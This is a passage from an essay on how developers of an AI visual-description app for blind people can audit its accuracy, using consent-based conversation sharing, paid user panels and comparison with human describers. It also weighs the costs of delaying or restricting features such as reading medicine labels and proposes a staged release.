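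The Maryland team used a better method. In the final interviews, the researchers went through the conversations with each participant, pointed out personal information and asked whether they could share each conversation in full, with parts removed, or not at all. Participants withheld ten of the 418 conversations, and the team removed personal details from 43 others. These were paid volunteers who had come to trust the researchers, so a company asking strangers should expect more refusals. The company can check for bias by comparing people who consent with those who don't on measures that don't require looking at their pictures, such as how often they retake a photograph. If the two groups differ a lot, the audit may not represent everyone.

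A developer can fill some of the gaps that an audit leaves by paying a panel of blind people to use the product for everyday tasks and report what happened, including when and why they gave up. It can also send them staged medicine packets, so nobody has to share a real prescription.

The cost is modest for a large company. Each participant in the Maryland study received $300 for an estimated 15 hours. Paying the 116 people in the earlier sample-size example $300 each would cost about $35,000, plus staff time, and sending 20 photographs each would take them far less than 15 hours. Panel members become skilled at using the product, so the developer should regularly replace some of them and include beginners, whom the diary study lacked.

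The developer should also give some of the same photographs to trained human describers. A model that misreads 6% of labels is nearly as accurate as people if they misread 5%, but it makes twelve times as many errors if they misread 0.5%. A second person can check the photographs on which the first person and the model disagree, although this will miss cases where both made the same mistake.

Tests on stored photographs understate what a human helper can do, because on a live call the helper can ask the user to turn the packet. The panel should therefore also try whole tasks, such as finding the dose on a box, with both the AI system and a live human helper, and record the errors, the time taken and the number of people who never got an answer.

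The response to each possible result should be agreed before these checks begin. If the whole interval for wrong answers is above the limit, the developer should restrict that use at once. If the interval includes the limit, the developer can add human help while collecting more photographs. The developer should repeat the check whenever the underlying model changes, even if the app looks the same to users.

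### What delay costs

The strongest reason to release an imperfect tool is that many blind people have no better tool available, or none that is as private. One respondent told Garg and colleagues, "If I ask a human, someone will know."

One participant in the diary study used the app to keep track of labelled boxes while moving house, and another, a Paralympic athlete, used it to check on her guide dog while running on a treadmill. A potter used it to learn how his work looked to sighted people. None of these uses required perfect accuracy, and waiting for it before releasing the app would have denied people all of them.

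For the hypothetical assistant, holding back clothing descriptions would prevent 80 wrong answers in every 1,000 questions and withhold 880 right ones. Holding back medicine labels would prevent 60 wrong answers and withhold 600 right ones. The ratios of right to wrong answers are almost the same, so the case for holding back the medicine feature depends on how much worse its errors are, which is not a reason to hold back clothing descriptions.

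Refusing to read a label can do harm even when the label is for medicine. Someone who can't read it may take the wrong tablet anyway, or miss a dose while waiting for help. Hanuschock and Silverman recommend that developers not censor descriptions without the user's consent, and a blind adult could reasonably object to a company deciding that they may not hear their own prescription. A developer could answer part of this objection by reading out the text the system can make out, saying plainly which parts are missing, and offering to have a person check the dose. The developer would have to test that version too, since users may hear the dose and ignore the caution.

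The surveys and diary studies that support early release recruited people who already used AI, so people who tried it and gave up are largely missing from the evidence. Early release can also turn users into unpaid testers without their knowledge.

A staged release reduces both problems. The developer can start with a few hundred blind volunteers who know the tool makes mistakes, pay them, and follow up with those who stop using it. It can then open each use to more people once the checked error rate for that use falls below its limit. Everyone might be able to use the tool for clothing within weeks, while its use for medicine labels might stay limited to the volunteers, with a human reader, for much longer.
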